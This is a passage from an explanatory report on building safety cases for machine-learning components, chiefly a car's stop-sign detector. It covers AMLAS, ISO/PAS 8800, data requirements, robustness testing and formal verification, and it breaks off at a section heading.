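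Even if the developer tests SR1 directly, two detectors can both meet it and miss very different shares of signs. At 50 km/h, a car takes 5.76 seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 173 frames in that time. Suppose a detector is wrong in 5% of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses a sign in all 173 frames is 0.05¹⁷³, or about 10⁻²²⁵. But a detector that finds 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finds the twentieth, perhaps because a branch covers half of it, is also wrong in 5% of frames. The car then misses 1 sign in 20, ten times the 1 in 200 assumed earlier.

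Paterson and colleagues write that the detector must detect "any stop sign" in 95% of frames. This could mean that the 95% applies to each sign separately, which would rule out a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame. But no detector finds every sign, so the engineers would still have to state how many signs may fall below 95%.

SR2 raises a similar problem. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-detection rate of 1% means about 1,080 false detections an hour before any filtering. If these are isolated, the decision software can ignore nearly all of them. But 1,080 frames also make up 36 seconds of video, enough for the detector to mistake six advertising boards for stop signs throughout the car's approach to each from 80 metres. Filtering would not remove these detections, and the car could brake for each board.

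A model can meet MLR2 on average and still fail in one condition. The requirement's levels make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If a tester pools all the images and no more than 5% of the signs are in heavy fog, a detector could miss every one of those signs and still reach 0.90 by finding 95% of the rest with no false detections. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that each performance requirement should name the conditions in which it applies, so that testers can check the model on well-defined parts of the operating domain. The conditions also need units, because two testers may disagree about what "high" rain is.

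Hawkins notes that if the model fails in one condition, engineers can sometimes renegotiate the requirement instead of retraining the model. For example, the car might only have to operate up to a certain level of fog. It then needs a way to recognise thicker fog and stop relying on the detector.

Tests on actual detectors confirm that a network can do well on ordinary scores and poorly on safety. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares three networks using precision, recall, mAP and a safety score that gives more weight to objects the car might hit. The network YOLOv3 had a precision of 0.82 but a safety score of 0.14 in one test, and a precision of 0.59 but a safety score of 0.48 in another. On a motorway, the network RRC detected the fewest objects of the three but the most that mattered for a collision. The safety score depends on its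 designers' view of what matters, so an assessor would have to examine that view too.

Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance. For the stop-sign detector, a developer could keep mAP for comparing models and add separate limits on missed signs, false alarms and position errors, measured at the confidence level the car will use.

### Deriving the score from the safety target

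In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found few attempts to derive a machine-learning component's safety requirements systematically from those for the whole system. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) shows how such requirements can be calculated for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign.

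The aircraft's safety assessment treats a missing warning as a minor failure because pilots are already looking out for the signs. The permitted probability of such a failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The assessment allocates part of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the learned component and halves that figure because an average flight encounters two signs. The probability that the component fails to confirm a sign must therefore be at most q = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

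The aircraft's speed and braking, the pilot's reaction time and the camera system together allow 12 images in which to detect a sign. Software confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them, in any order. Confirmation fails if the model misses it in 7 or more. If the model misses a sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is:

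P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The probability of failure reaches the limit q when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires p ≤ 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. At p = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of failure of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

The 0.9 figure resembles the one in MLR1, but it is a recall, and an assessor can check how it was derived. It also depends on the confirmation rule. According to Pai, a rule that needs only 5 detections would allow the model to miss a sign in about 18% of images, while one that needs 7 would allow about 9%. Requiring fewer detections makes false alarms more likely, so engineers have to choose the rule and the model's requirements together.

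Pai also estimates how many images the test needs. For the measured error to be within ε of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ, the developer needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent samples. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, that comes to 26,393. Consecutive images of the same sign are not independent, so twelve of them do not count as twelve samples.

Like SR1, the derivation wrongly assumes that consecutive images of a sign are independent. Pai acknowledges this but says the assumption only helps to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the component without it. That defence works only if they test the full sequence of images from each approach to a sign, as well as single images. If a model misses every image of one sign in ten and detects the other nine in every image, its recall is 0.9, but it fails to confirm signs 500 times as often as q allows.

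The calculation also leaves out false alarms. It assumes that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign, and Pai says that the requirements are too optimistic until the method covers false detections. If the stop-sign detector used the 6-of-12 rule and its false detections were independent, a false-detection rate of 1% per frame would produce less than one false alarm in 10,000 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in all 12 frames would cause a false alarm every time.

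### Limiting how long errors last

Engineers can rely less on the assumption that errors are independent by limiting how long an error may last. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* for a system that keeps a car in its motorway lane using a model that finds lane markings. The probability that the car leaves a safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From that they derive that the car's estimate of its position in the lane may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. They then require the model to have a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

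An assessor can trace most of this chain but could challenge some of the steps. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.973 if errors tend to persist from frame to frame, yet they set the requirement at 0.889. They justify the lower figure by citing other protections in the car and validation results, and an assessor would want to know how much each contributes. They also limit the mean squared error of the detected markings to 0.66 metres, but a squared error should be in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the original limit.

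Some inputs may make the model fail every time, and Shahbeigi and colleagues require developers to eliminate such failures before release, whatever the model's overall probability of failure. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, developers must repeat the safety process, because the assumptions behind their probability figures no longer hold. For example, a stop-sign detector has such a failure if it misses every sign that has the low sun behind it, even if its recall over all the test images is well above 0.9.

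## How is the safety argument built?

An assessor may still have doubts about a test result that meets MLR1. The requirement may not match the hazard, the test images may be too similar to the training images, or the car may run a different version of the model than the developers tested. A developer who writes the safety argument from scratch will probably overlook some of these problems.

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) to prevent this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and 17 activities. Paterson and colleagues revised the last stage in 2025 and added an activity. Developers carry out the activities while they build the model, and they complete one part of the safety argument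 at the end of each stage. If testing reveals a problem, they return to an earlier stage and change its part of the argument.

### Argument patterns

An argument pattern is a safety argument with the details left blank. AMLAS provides one for each stage, drawn in GSN with the blanks marked by curly brackets. The top claim of the first pattern is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The developer of the stop-sign detector replaces "{ML component}" with the detector's name. Four context boxes hold references to specific documents, such as version 2.04 of the system and architecture report, so an assessor can check which car and which roads the claim covers.

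A label on one arrow in the diagram gives the number of performance requirements, and the developer writes a separate claim for each. A detector with separate limits on missed signs, false alarms and position errors would need three claims. A choice symbol lets the developer support a claim by testing, by mathematical proof or by both. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. Suppose a company has a finished argument for a stop-sign detector in a car that also carries a map of every stop sign. The engineers allowed the detector to miss more signs because the map would show them. If the company copies the argument for a car without a map and changes only the names, the diagram will still look complete, with evidence in all the right places, but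 the requirement at the top will be too lenient.

A pattern reduces this risk because its blank for the system description prompts the developer to think about the new car, but someone can still paste in the old description. The York guidance contains a harmless slip of this kind. Its instructions for the last activity, which should produce the deployment argument, repeat those for the verification argument word for word, including the document labels.

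### The six stages

The table shows what each stage claims and produces. Each stage also produces its completed argument.

| Stage | Central claim | Main documents and other products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The model, as developed, satisfies those requirements. | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
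| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; log of how the team made them; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient. | The model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement. | Verification results; verification log |
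| 6. Deployment | The deployed component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. | 2021 version: log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results. 2025 version: log of deployment assumptions; platform validation report; integration test plan and results |

In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. For the stop-sign detector, this produces requirements SR1 to SR3. The requirements depend on what else could catch an error. Hawkins and colleagues accept less demanding requirements for a learned component if a conventional component backs it up. They also want developers to consider the people involved, including their tendency to trust a machine too much. A cancer-screening system, for example, needs different requirements depending on how closely a clinician checks its output.

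The scoping argument has one branch for the component's development and another for its deployment. It also assumes that the hazard analysis for the whole system identified the right requirements. AMLAS leaves the evidence for this to the system's safety case. If the car's engineers never thought of sudden braking as a hazard, a developer could follow AMLAS carefully and produce a well-supported argument for a detector that causes rear-end collisions.

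In the requirements stage, developers translate the component's requirements into ML safety requirements. They then have to support two claims, that the translation is valid and that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements. Expert reviews or simulations support the first claim, and the verification stage supports the second. Keeping the claims separate helps locate the fault in the detector described earlier, which reaches an mAP of 0.90 but misses signs in 10% of frames. Its test results support the claim that it meets MLR1, but the translation from SR1 is faulty, and further testing against MLR1 would not fix that.

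The data stage starts with requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team then produces three data sets: development data for training the model, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data, which the developers do not see. In the safety argument, the team claims that the data meet the data requirements, and that these requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets the ML safety requirements. The team claims only that such a model is possible because good data cannot guarantee a good model.

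In the learning stage, developers train candidate models, test them and choose one. They record in a development log why they chose the network, settings and training procedure. In the stop-sign example, several candidates meet the requirements, so the developers look for the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. To judge this, they must consider what each kind of error would make the car do. If no candidate passes, they return to the data or the requirements, because it is much harder to see what to change in a trained model than in a program.

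In AMLAS, verification directly supports the claim that the model meets its requirements. The data and learning arguments support the claim indirectly, through assurance claim points, which are places in the diagram where the author gives further reasons for confidence. A developer whose model fails verification therefore has no case, even with excellent data and a detailed log. If the verification results are good but there is no record of the data, the case is easy to doubt, because nobody can rule out that the test images were also used in training.

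In the verification stage, people who did not develop the model check it against every ML safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues say the degree of independence should depend on how critical the model is, and may extend to separate teams or organisations. For the safety argument, the developer has to show that the model passed, that the test data are adequate for the requirement and the operating domain, and that the test computer is sufficiently like the one in the car.

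Developers can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a stated property. They then have to justify the link between that property and the requirement. For example, a proof might show that the detector gives the same answer for one image as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a result like this gives little information about how the detector performs in rain.

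The two versions of AMLAS handle deployment differently. In the 2021 version, developers predict how the model's inputs and outputs could go wrong, then argue that the rest of the system will detect and tolerate these errors. For example, if a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output for a few frames, the car can keep treating the person as present, because people don't suddenly disappear. In the 2025 version, developers list their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and check that these still hold in the finished product.

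In the stop-sign example, the developers train the detector with a software library called TensorFlow, but the car's small computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's parameters less precisely. The model in the car therefore differs slightly from the one that passed verification, so the developers have to repeat the verification on the car's hardware. A developer could sensibly use both versions of this stage, because a list of predicted errors would not reveal the change of library, and checking the library would not show what the car does when a sign disappears for a few frames.

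### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

AMLAS (2021) is voluntary guidance for any industry, while ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for AI in road vehicles. Hawkins, AMLAS's lead author, shows how the two fit together with a stop-sign argument for ISO/PAS 8800. Its five parts cover the allocated requirements, the ML safety requirements, the data, the model and its verification, and correspond to the first five stages of AMLAS. The specification also covers integration into the vehicle, but his example leaves this out and does not address every requirement.

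Much of what ISO/PAS 8800 adds concerns the link between the AI system and the rest of the car. Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to its origin, such as a safety requirement for the system, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance. If the AI system meets a requirement only for some inputs, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the car, who can then restrict where the car drives or add another protection.

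The specification also describes the AI system's inputs in two ways. The semantic input space is what the system may encounter, such as roads, signs and weather. The syntactic input space is the form of the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. A new camera can change the form of the data, so the developer may need new evidence even if the operating domain is unchanged.

Developers must also carry out a safety analysis of the data set. They identify how the data could be inadequate, what might cause this, and whether it could lead the system to violate a safety requirement. For random hardware faults and ordinary programming errors, ISO/PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics. The safety argument for the model therefore depends on a separate argument for the computer that runs it.

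Verification must give confidence that the AI system has no unintended functionality. This is especially difficult for a learned function, because nobody can trace its fitted parameters to requirements. In Hawkins's example, testers use images of difficult conditions and measure how much haze the model can tolerate. Such tests may find unintended behaviour, but they can't show that none is left.

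### What the Adelard templates add

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates at Adelard for Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. They had in mind an autonomous transport vehicle and a surveillance drone, both with only passive defences such as armour. The templates are loose structures with long explanations, meant to help users work out their own arguments. They are deliberately unlike a template for a standard legal will, where someone has already done the thinking and the user only fills in the details.

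The templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which allows five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent claim, making it more precise, calculating or proving a value in it, and connecting it to evidence. Each step needs a side claim to explain why it is valid. For example, a developer may replace "the detector is safe" with "the detector meets SR1 to SR3" only after showing that those requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Hawkins's wording of SR2 is ambiguous, so it would not count as well-defined.

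The Adelard argument has three main parts, in which the developer shows that the requirements capture everything needed for safety, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. The templates for requirements and hazard analysis therefore cover much of what AMLAS assumes in its scoping stage. Another covers changes to the system over time. A company could use AMLAS for the detector and the Adelard templates for the vehicle around it, though it would have to reconcile the two notations.

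Bloomfield and colleagues also separate what a piece of evidence shows from whether anyone should trust it. A test report may show that the detector met its limit, but the assessor also needs to know whether the testers were competent and tested the right version. The evidence for those two points needs checking too, which Bloomfield and colleagues admit "could get horribly recursive". They suggest making a single claim about trustworthiness for the whole safety case when the same procedures produced most of the evidence.

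Bloomfield and colleagues also note that the templates do not fully cover the division of work between people and machines, the software platforms that run learned functions, or principles such as fairness. Before publication, they had discussed the templates with experts at workshops but had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle.

### SMIRK, a test of the whole method

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues believe they were the first outside York to apply AMLAS comprehensively. They built SMIRK, an emergency-braking function that looks for pedestrians in camera images, and ran it in a simulator of the kind the car industry uses. SMIRK combines YOLO, a type of network that finds and classifies objects in a single pass, with a check for images unlike those YOLO was trained on. The team published the software and the complete safety case so that others could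 study and reuse them.

Borg and colleagues chose a very limited operating domain, but the safety case was still large. It contains all 34 items labelled in the 2021 version of AMLAS. There is a little less paperwork than that count implies, because six of the items are blank argument patterns, three are data sets and one is the model itself. Even so, a developer who wants to cover night driving, snow and motorways can expect much more work.

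The team had particular trouble with negative examples, which teach a model what is not a pedestrian. They found that using simulated data limits how valid these examples are. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, so it may lack the shop mannequins, posters of people and coats hanging in doorways that can appear on a real street. A model could therefore raise few false alarms in the simulator but still brake for a poster in town.

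Borg and colleagues also found the usual measures of object detection so unintuitive that their own staff needed training to interpret them. An assessor from another field would probably need the same training. Choosing between candidate models was also difficult. The team ranked them with a formula, which required deciding how many unnecessary stops were acceptable in exchange for detecting more pedestrians. They concluded that everyone on the project needs to agree on that trade-off, because it is easily mistaken for a technical detail.

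Borg and colleagues claim to have shown sufficient evidence for the learned component in SMIRK, but the claim applies only to simulation. SMIRK brakes in the simulator, so testers could see the consequences of an error, which they cannot do when they test a model on stored images. A car maker that reused the published safety case would have to add evidence that the simulated streets and pedestrians are sufficiently like real ones. It would also need separate evidence about deliberate attacks, which SMIRK's case leaves out.

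### Other applications of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues summarise several other applications. In one, Hawkins and others applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system. They built the argument around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and explained how they controlled both at each stage. This shows that the method works for systems other than cars. It is weaker evidence than SMIRK that newcomers can use AMLAS, because Hawkins helped create the method.

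The AI Clinician was a harder case. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to good outcomes, whereas AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning. Festor and others found the first two stages especially difficult because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain, and doctors may disagree about the right dose for a patient.

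Clinicians, developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatment scenarios and worked out how the model's recommendations could contribute to them. From these scenarios they derived specific safety requirements and constraints, including some on how the model was trained. This made the problem more manageable because doctors may recognise a dangerous dose even when they can't name the ideal one.

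The deployment of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed a problem with the scoping assumption. Users encountered a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that only checked whether the system reported cancer would have counted these cases as successes, so the developers had to return to the hazard analysis.

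These applications show that teams can use AMLAS to build a safety case, and that its early stages force them to discuss what could go wrong. They do not show that AMLAS makes the resulting systems safer. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without the method. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how feasible AMLAS is and how well it produces a clear safety case.

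### What AMLAS leaves unsettled

Paterson and colleagues say that how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements remains an open question. For example, AMLAS requires developers to justify how they translate SR1 into MLR1, but it doesn't supply a method for calculating the translation.

They also concede that nobody has settled how to justify the criteria for data on safety grounds. The stop-sign example requires an equal number of images for every type of road sign but gives no safety reason for this. Equal numbers may help the model recognise rare signs, but they have no obvious connection with the hazard. A missed stop sign is usually more dangerous than a missed parking sign, so a developer might do better to collect more images of stop signs.

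The last open question is how to monitor a function so that its requirements and test evidence remain valid throughout its life. AMLAS includes a claim that the developer will manage any violation of the deployment assumptions, but building a monitor that detects every important violation is much harder than stating the claim. Paterson and colleagues add that AMLAS needs to be combined with methods for the whole system. They recommend York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, or an industry standard such as ISO 21448, which covers vehicles that are unsafe even though nothing in them has broken.

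### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Large language models are outside the scope of AMLAS. They are difficult to fit in because the developer has to describe the component's function, its environment and the hazards it could contribute to during the scoping stage. People may use the same language model to write a poem, summarise a patient's notes or control a computer, so its developer can't derive one set of safety requirements for all these uses.

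A company that uses a language model for one job can describe the scope more easily. Suppose a hospital wants one to turn doctors' dictation into referral letters. The hospital can identify a wrong drug dose as a hazard, set a limit on such errors and test the model on its own recordings. But if it bought the model from a supplier, it probably can't examine the training data or the development log. It would then have verification results but lack the data and learning arguments that AMLAS uses to make those results more credible.

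The developer of a general-purpose model has a different problem, because a safety case applies to a stated use and environment, and customers choose much of both after the model's release. The developer could limit the permitted uses, but would then need evidence that the limits work. Feakins and colleagues describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, as still at an early stage.

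Training itself can also be hazardous, which AMLAS does not address. In AMLAS, training produces a model and a log, and the danger begins when the model goes into a product. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI said it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", where alignment means that the model behaves as its developers intend.

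A safety case for such a run would need a top claim about the training itself, for example that the model is acceptably unlikely to cause harm outside the company while it trains. Results from smaller runs could support this claim only if the developer had good reason to believe that a larger run would produce similar behaviour. This is difficult to show, because a larger run may give the model abilities that the smaller ones did not. An assessor would also want the developer to state in advance which results would be good enough to start the run and which would stop it.

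## What has to be shown about the data and the trained model?

The safety argument for the stop-sign detector needs evidence that an argument for programmed software does not. The developer has to show that the images can replace a detailed specification, and that the trained model behaves acceptably on images outside the collected data. The evidence about the data comes first, because a good test score means little if the test images don't represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

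### Five requirements for the images

Paterson and colleagues name four properties the data should have. Relevance is how well the data represent the operating domain and the system that will use the model. Accuracy depends on how the team collects, processes and labels the data. Balance concerns the number of samples in each class, such as each type of sign. Completeness is how well the samples cover the conditions listed in the robustness requirement, MLR2.

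The stop-sign example turns these properties into five data requirements, DR1 to DR5. According to Hawkins, the team has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign from German roads, but the car will drive in Britain.

| Requirement | Property | What the data must satisfy | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | All images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera. | The car has a different camera, but its performance is comparable and its images have the same resolution. |
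| DR2 | Relevance | All signs in the images are found on UK roads. | The team looked for images with irrelevant signs and removed them. |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Each bounding box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. | The team trained the labellers and inspected a random sample of boxes. |
| DR4 | Balance | Every type of UK road sign has the same number of samples. | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs. |
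| DR5 | Completeness | There are samples for each viable combination of conditions. | The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. |

DR1 is hard to judge because nobody has quantified "sufficiently representative". Two cameras with the same resolution can perform differently in low sun or darkness. Hawkins notes that the images should also reflect the camera's position on the car, which the check omits. In the eye-disease experiment described earlier, networks that performed similarly on familiar cameras behaved differently on a new one. A stronger check would be to mount both cameras on one car, drive it past signs and compare the detector's results on their images.

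The team can meet DR2 by deleting images of German signs that Britain does not use, but this adds no images of British signs. The stop sign is much the same in both countries, but its surroundings differ because British traffic drives on the left and most signs stand on that side.

Sign-recognition networks can lose accuracy when they are tested on another country's signs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes results for some small networks trained on German signs. The developers also tested them on the types of sign that Belgian and Chinese collections share with the German one. One network's accuracy was 96.5% on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese signs. Another scored 95.3%, 87.8% and 83.9%. The comparison is not exact, because the German test included types of sign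 that the foreign ones left out. These networks are also much simpler than a modern detector, and nobody tested them on British signs. Still, a loss of about eight points between neighbouring countries is a good reason to ask for British test images.

Hawkins's developers started training the detector from a network already used in a self-driving truck, because the scenes are similar and this makes training faster. The starting parameters therefore depend on the truck's data, which DR1 to DR5 do not cover. If the testers later use any of the truck's images, they will be testing the detector partly on data that was used to train it.

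### Labels and numbers

DR3 would allow a labeller to draw a box around the entire image, because it only requires the box to contain the sign. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, the requirement also needs to limit how much extra space a box may include.

Checking a random sample of boxes cannot find a stop sign that nobody labelled, because it has no box, so someone has to search whole images again for missing labels. An unlabelled sign can train the detector to ignore stop signs, and during testing a correct detection of it counts as a false alarm. Public test sets contain enough wrong labels to make this search worthwhile. The developer should report how many images the team inspected and how many errors it found.

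Hawkins's version of DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. The German collection cannot meet this because it has no images of signs that exist only in Britain. Merging the wildlife signs also changes the requirement from equal numbers of each sign to equal numbers of each class. Neither problem matters much for stop signs, but an assessor who finds DR4 marked as satisfied may start to doubt the other checks.

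### What is a "viable combination"?

The calculations in this part are independent checks, not Hawkins's or Paterson and colleagues' own.

The levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, hidden area and damage in MLR2 make 1,728 combinations for each type of sign, as calculated earlier, or 74,304 for all 43 classes. With 52,000 images, at least 22,000 of these combinations would have no image. If the classes were equal in size, there would be about 1,200 images of stop signs, too few for one per combination.

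The word "viable" could be read as excluding combinations that cannot occur, which would reduce the number. If glare occurred only in bright light, for example, half of the combinations would be excluded, leaving 37,152 across all classes. The collection would then have about 1.4 images per combination. But headlights cause glare at night, so the developer would need to defend every exclusion.

"Viable" could also mean possible within the operating domain, and a narrow domain makes the data requirement much easier to meet. The safety argument in the first section covered only daylight and dry weather or light rain. If it also excluded fog, each sign would have 2 × 1 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. There would be about eight stop-sign images per combination if they were evenly spread. That is still too few to measure a miss rate, but there would be enough images to cover every combination.

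Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions, which here means 183 pairs for each type of sign. Each image covers 15 pairs, so this needs far fewer images. However, Hawkins's example of an especially difficult case, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, combines three conditions, so a collection could cover every pair and still not include it.

The team in the example counted how often each condition occurred, which is a weaker check than any of these. A collection can have many images taken in fog and many taken in darkness but none taken in fog at night. The developer should show the counts for combinations of conditions and explain why any combinations with no images are acceptable.

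Practitioners also have trouble specifying data. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Six said that requirements for the variety or completeness of data were missing. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, which requires developers to trace data requirements to safety requirements. Developers can trace DR5 this way, but it does not specify how much of the data should be in darkness.

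### Synthetic rain

Hawkins's team fills gaps in its data with altered photographs, using simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare. The team then inspects a random sample. This is a sensible way to train for conditions that are rare or dangerous to photograph. It also lets the team change one condition while keeping the sign and the road the same.

A person looking at an altered photograph can tell whether the rain seems realistic, but not whether it affects the detector as real rain would. A generator may add convincing streaks but leave out the drops on the windscreen, the reflections on the road and the spray behind lorries that come with real rain. DR1 applies to all images, so the developer has to show that the synthetic ones are also representative of what the car's camera records.

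The best evidence would be a test on real photographs taken in heavy rain, after training on synthetic rain. If the detector does much worse on real rain, the synthetic images have not made up for the missing real ones. The team also shouldn't rely on the same generator for both training and testing, because the detector could learn to handle only that generator's rain. Ten rainy versions of one photograph still show only one sign in one place, so they all have to stay in the same data set. Otherwise, the detector may be tested on a sign it has already seen.

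### Three data sets

The developer keeps separate data for development, internal testing and verification, as AMLAS requires. In Hawkins's example, the internal test data are 20% of the images in each class. The testers run a model on the verification data only when the developers consider the model ready for release.

Internal test data are not enough because choosing the candidate that scores best on them partly selects for luck. Suppose developers test 50 candidates on 240 images of stop signs, and each candidate has a true miss rate of 5%, or about 12 images. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will probably miss only about 5, which looks like a miss rate of 2%. Real candidates tend to make some of the same errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the winner would still look better than it is. Testing the chosen candidate on new images removes this bias.

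Hawkins says that people who were not involved in development should create the verification data. This keeps the developers from tuning the model to the test. The testers also need images from different streets, because the detector may recognise junctions from the development data. Verification images from British roads would solve this problem and provide better evidence for DR1 and DR2.

The separation between development and verification data is easiest to lose when a model fails. The developers need some information about the images it got wrong to fix it. Once they use those images to improve the model, the images become development data, and the testers need new ones for the next attempt. A safety case should therefore record how many times the team ran verification and what the developers learned each time.

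### Why the verification data should be hard

Paterson and colleagues say verification data do not have to be balanced, and should contain more difficult but realistic cases than the car would normally meet. Testers should look for images that might make the model fail. In the example, they add images at the extremes of each condition and ask experts which combinations of conditions cause trouble for drivers or for earlier automated vehicles.

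Suppose the detector misses 20% of signs in heavy fog and 0.5% otherwise, and heavy fog accounts for 1% of signs on the road. A random sample of 1,000 signs would include about 10 in heavy fog, and the detector would miss about 2 of them, too few to show how serious the problem is. If half of the 1,000 signs were in heavy fog, the detector would miss about 100 of those, which would make the weakness clear.

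The overall result from the harder test is a miss rate of about 10%, which is far higher than the rate on the road. To estimate that, the testers have to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.5% ≈ 0.7%

The developer needs the 0.7% to calculate overall risk and the 20% to decide whether the car should be allowed to drive in heavy fog. An mAP is harder to reweight, because precision depends on which images are in the test.

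### How much fog can the detector take?

A robustness test makes a condition steadily worse until the model no longer meets its requirement. In the stop-sign example, the testers use a method called DeepCert to add haze to the images. Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps an mAP of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues present the same limit in a plot they call illustrative, so it is safer to treat 0.5 as an example of the evidence a developer could produce than as a measured limit.

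If a developer obtained this result, someone would still have to convert 0.5 into an amount of fog. Suppose the haze level is the share of each pixel's value that comes from the fog, and visibility is the distance at which only 5% of an object's light gets through. A haze level of 0.5 then corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but about 90 metres for a sign 20 metres away, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. When visibility is 100 metres, the haze level for a sign at 80 metres is about 0.91. On these assumptions, which come from neither work, the test would not support SR1 in thick fog.

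The test is meant to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. To show this, the developer would also have to test drivers on the same images or roads. Haze is only one of the six conditions in MLR2, and a detector that can spot a clean sign in haze may miss a dirty one.

ISO/PAS 8800 expects developers to choose such tests systematically, using ordinary software testing methods such as testing at the boundaries of each condition and guessing where errors are likely. Each test needs a pass/fail criterion set beforehand, so that developers can't decide how much fog is normal after seeing the haze curve.

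### What does a proof of local robustness prove?

Testers can only try some levels of haze and some versions of each image. Formal verification can cover every possible change within a stated range. The usual property is local robustness. Let x be an image, xᵢ the value of its i-th number, and h(x) the model's answer. The model is locally robust at x with radius ε if:

h(x′) = h(x) for every image x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

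Many verification tools prove this by calculating upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the proof is complete. But the bounds are often too wide. For example, if a value v lies between 0 and 1, then v − v is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms separately calculates bounds of −1 and 1. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each, but the number of cases can grow so quickly that the tool runs out of time.

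A completed proof is stronger than any number of tests on slightly altered copies of the same image, because it rules out every exception within the range. This is useful against an attacker who makes tiny changes to the pixels. But the proof does not cover the next photograph, and the range rarely matches the changes that occur on a road. If the sign moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels at the edges of its white letters change from red to white, a far larger change than a typical ε allows.

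DeepCert makes the property more meaningful by using the haze level as ε. According to Paterson and colleagues, it can prove that no haze below a certain level changes the classification of any image in the verification set. The proof covers only the images in that set, and only their classification. A detector first has to find the sign and draw a box around it, so Paterson and colleagues propose a different method for the boxes.

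Proofs about physical changes can cover very small ranges. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves while it views objects indoors. The movements it gives as examples are 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the movements of a car's camera when the engine is running.

### How large a network can be verified?

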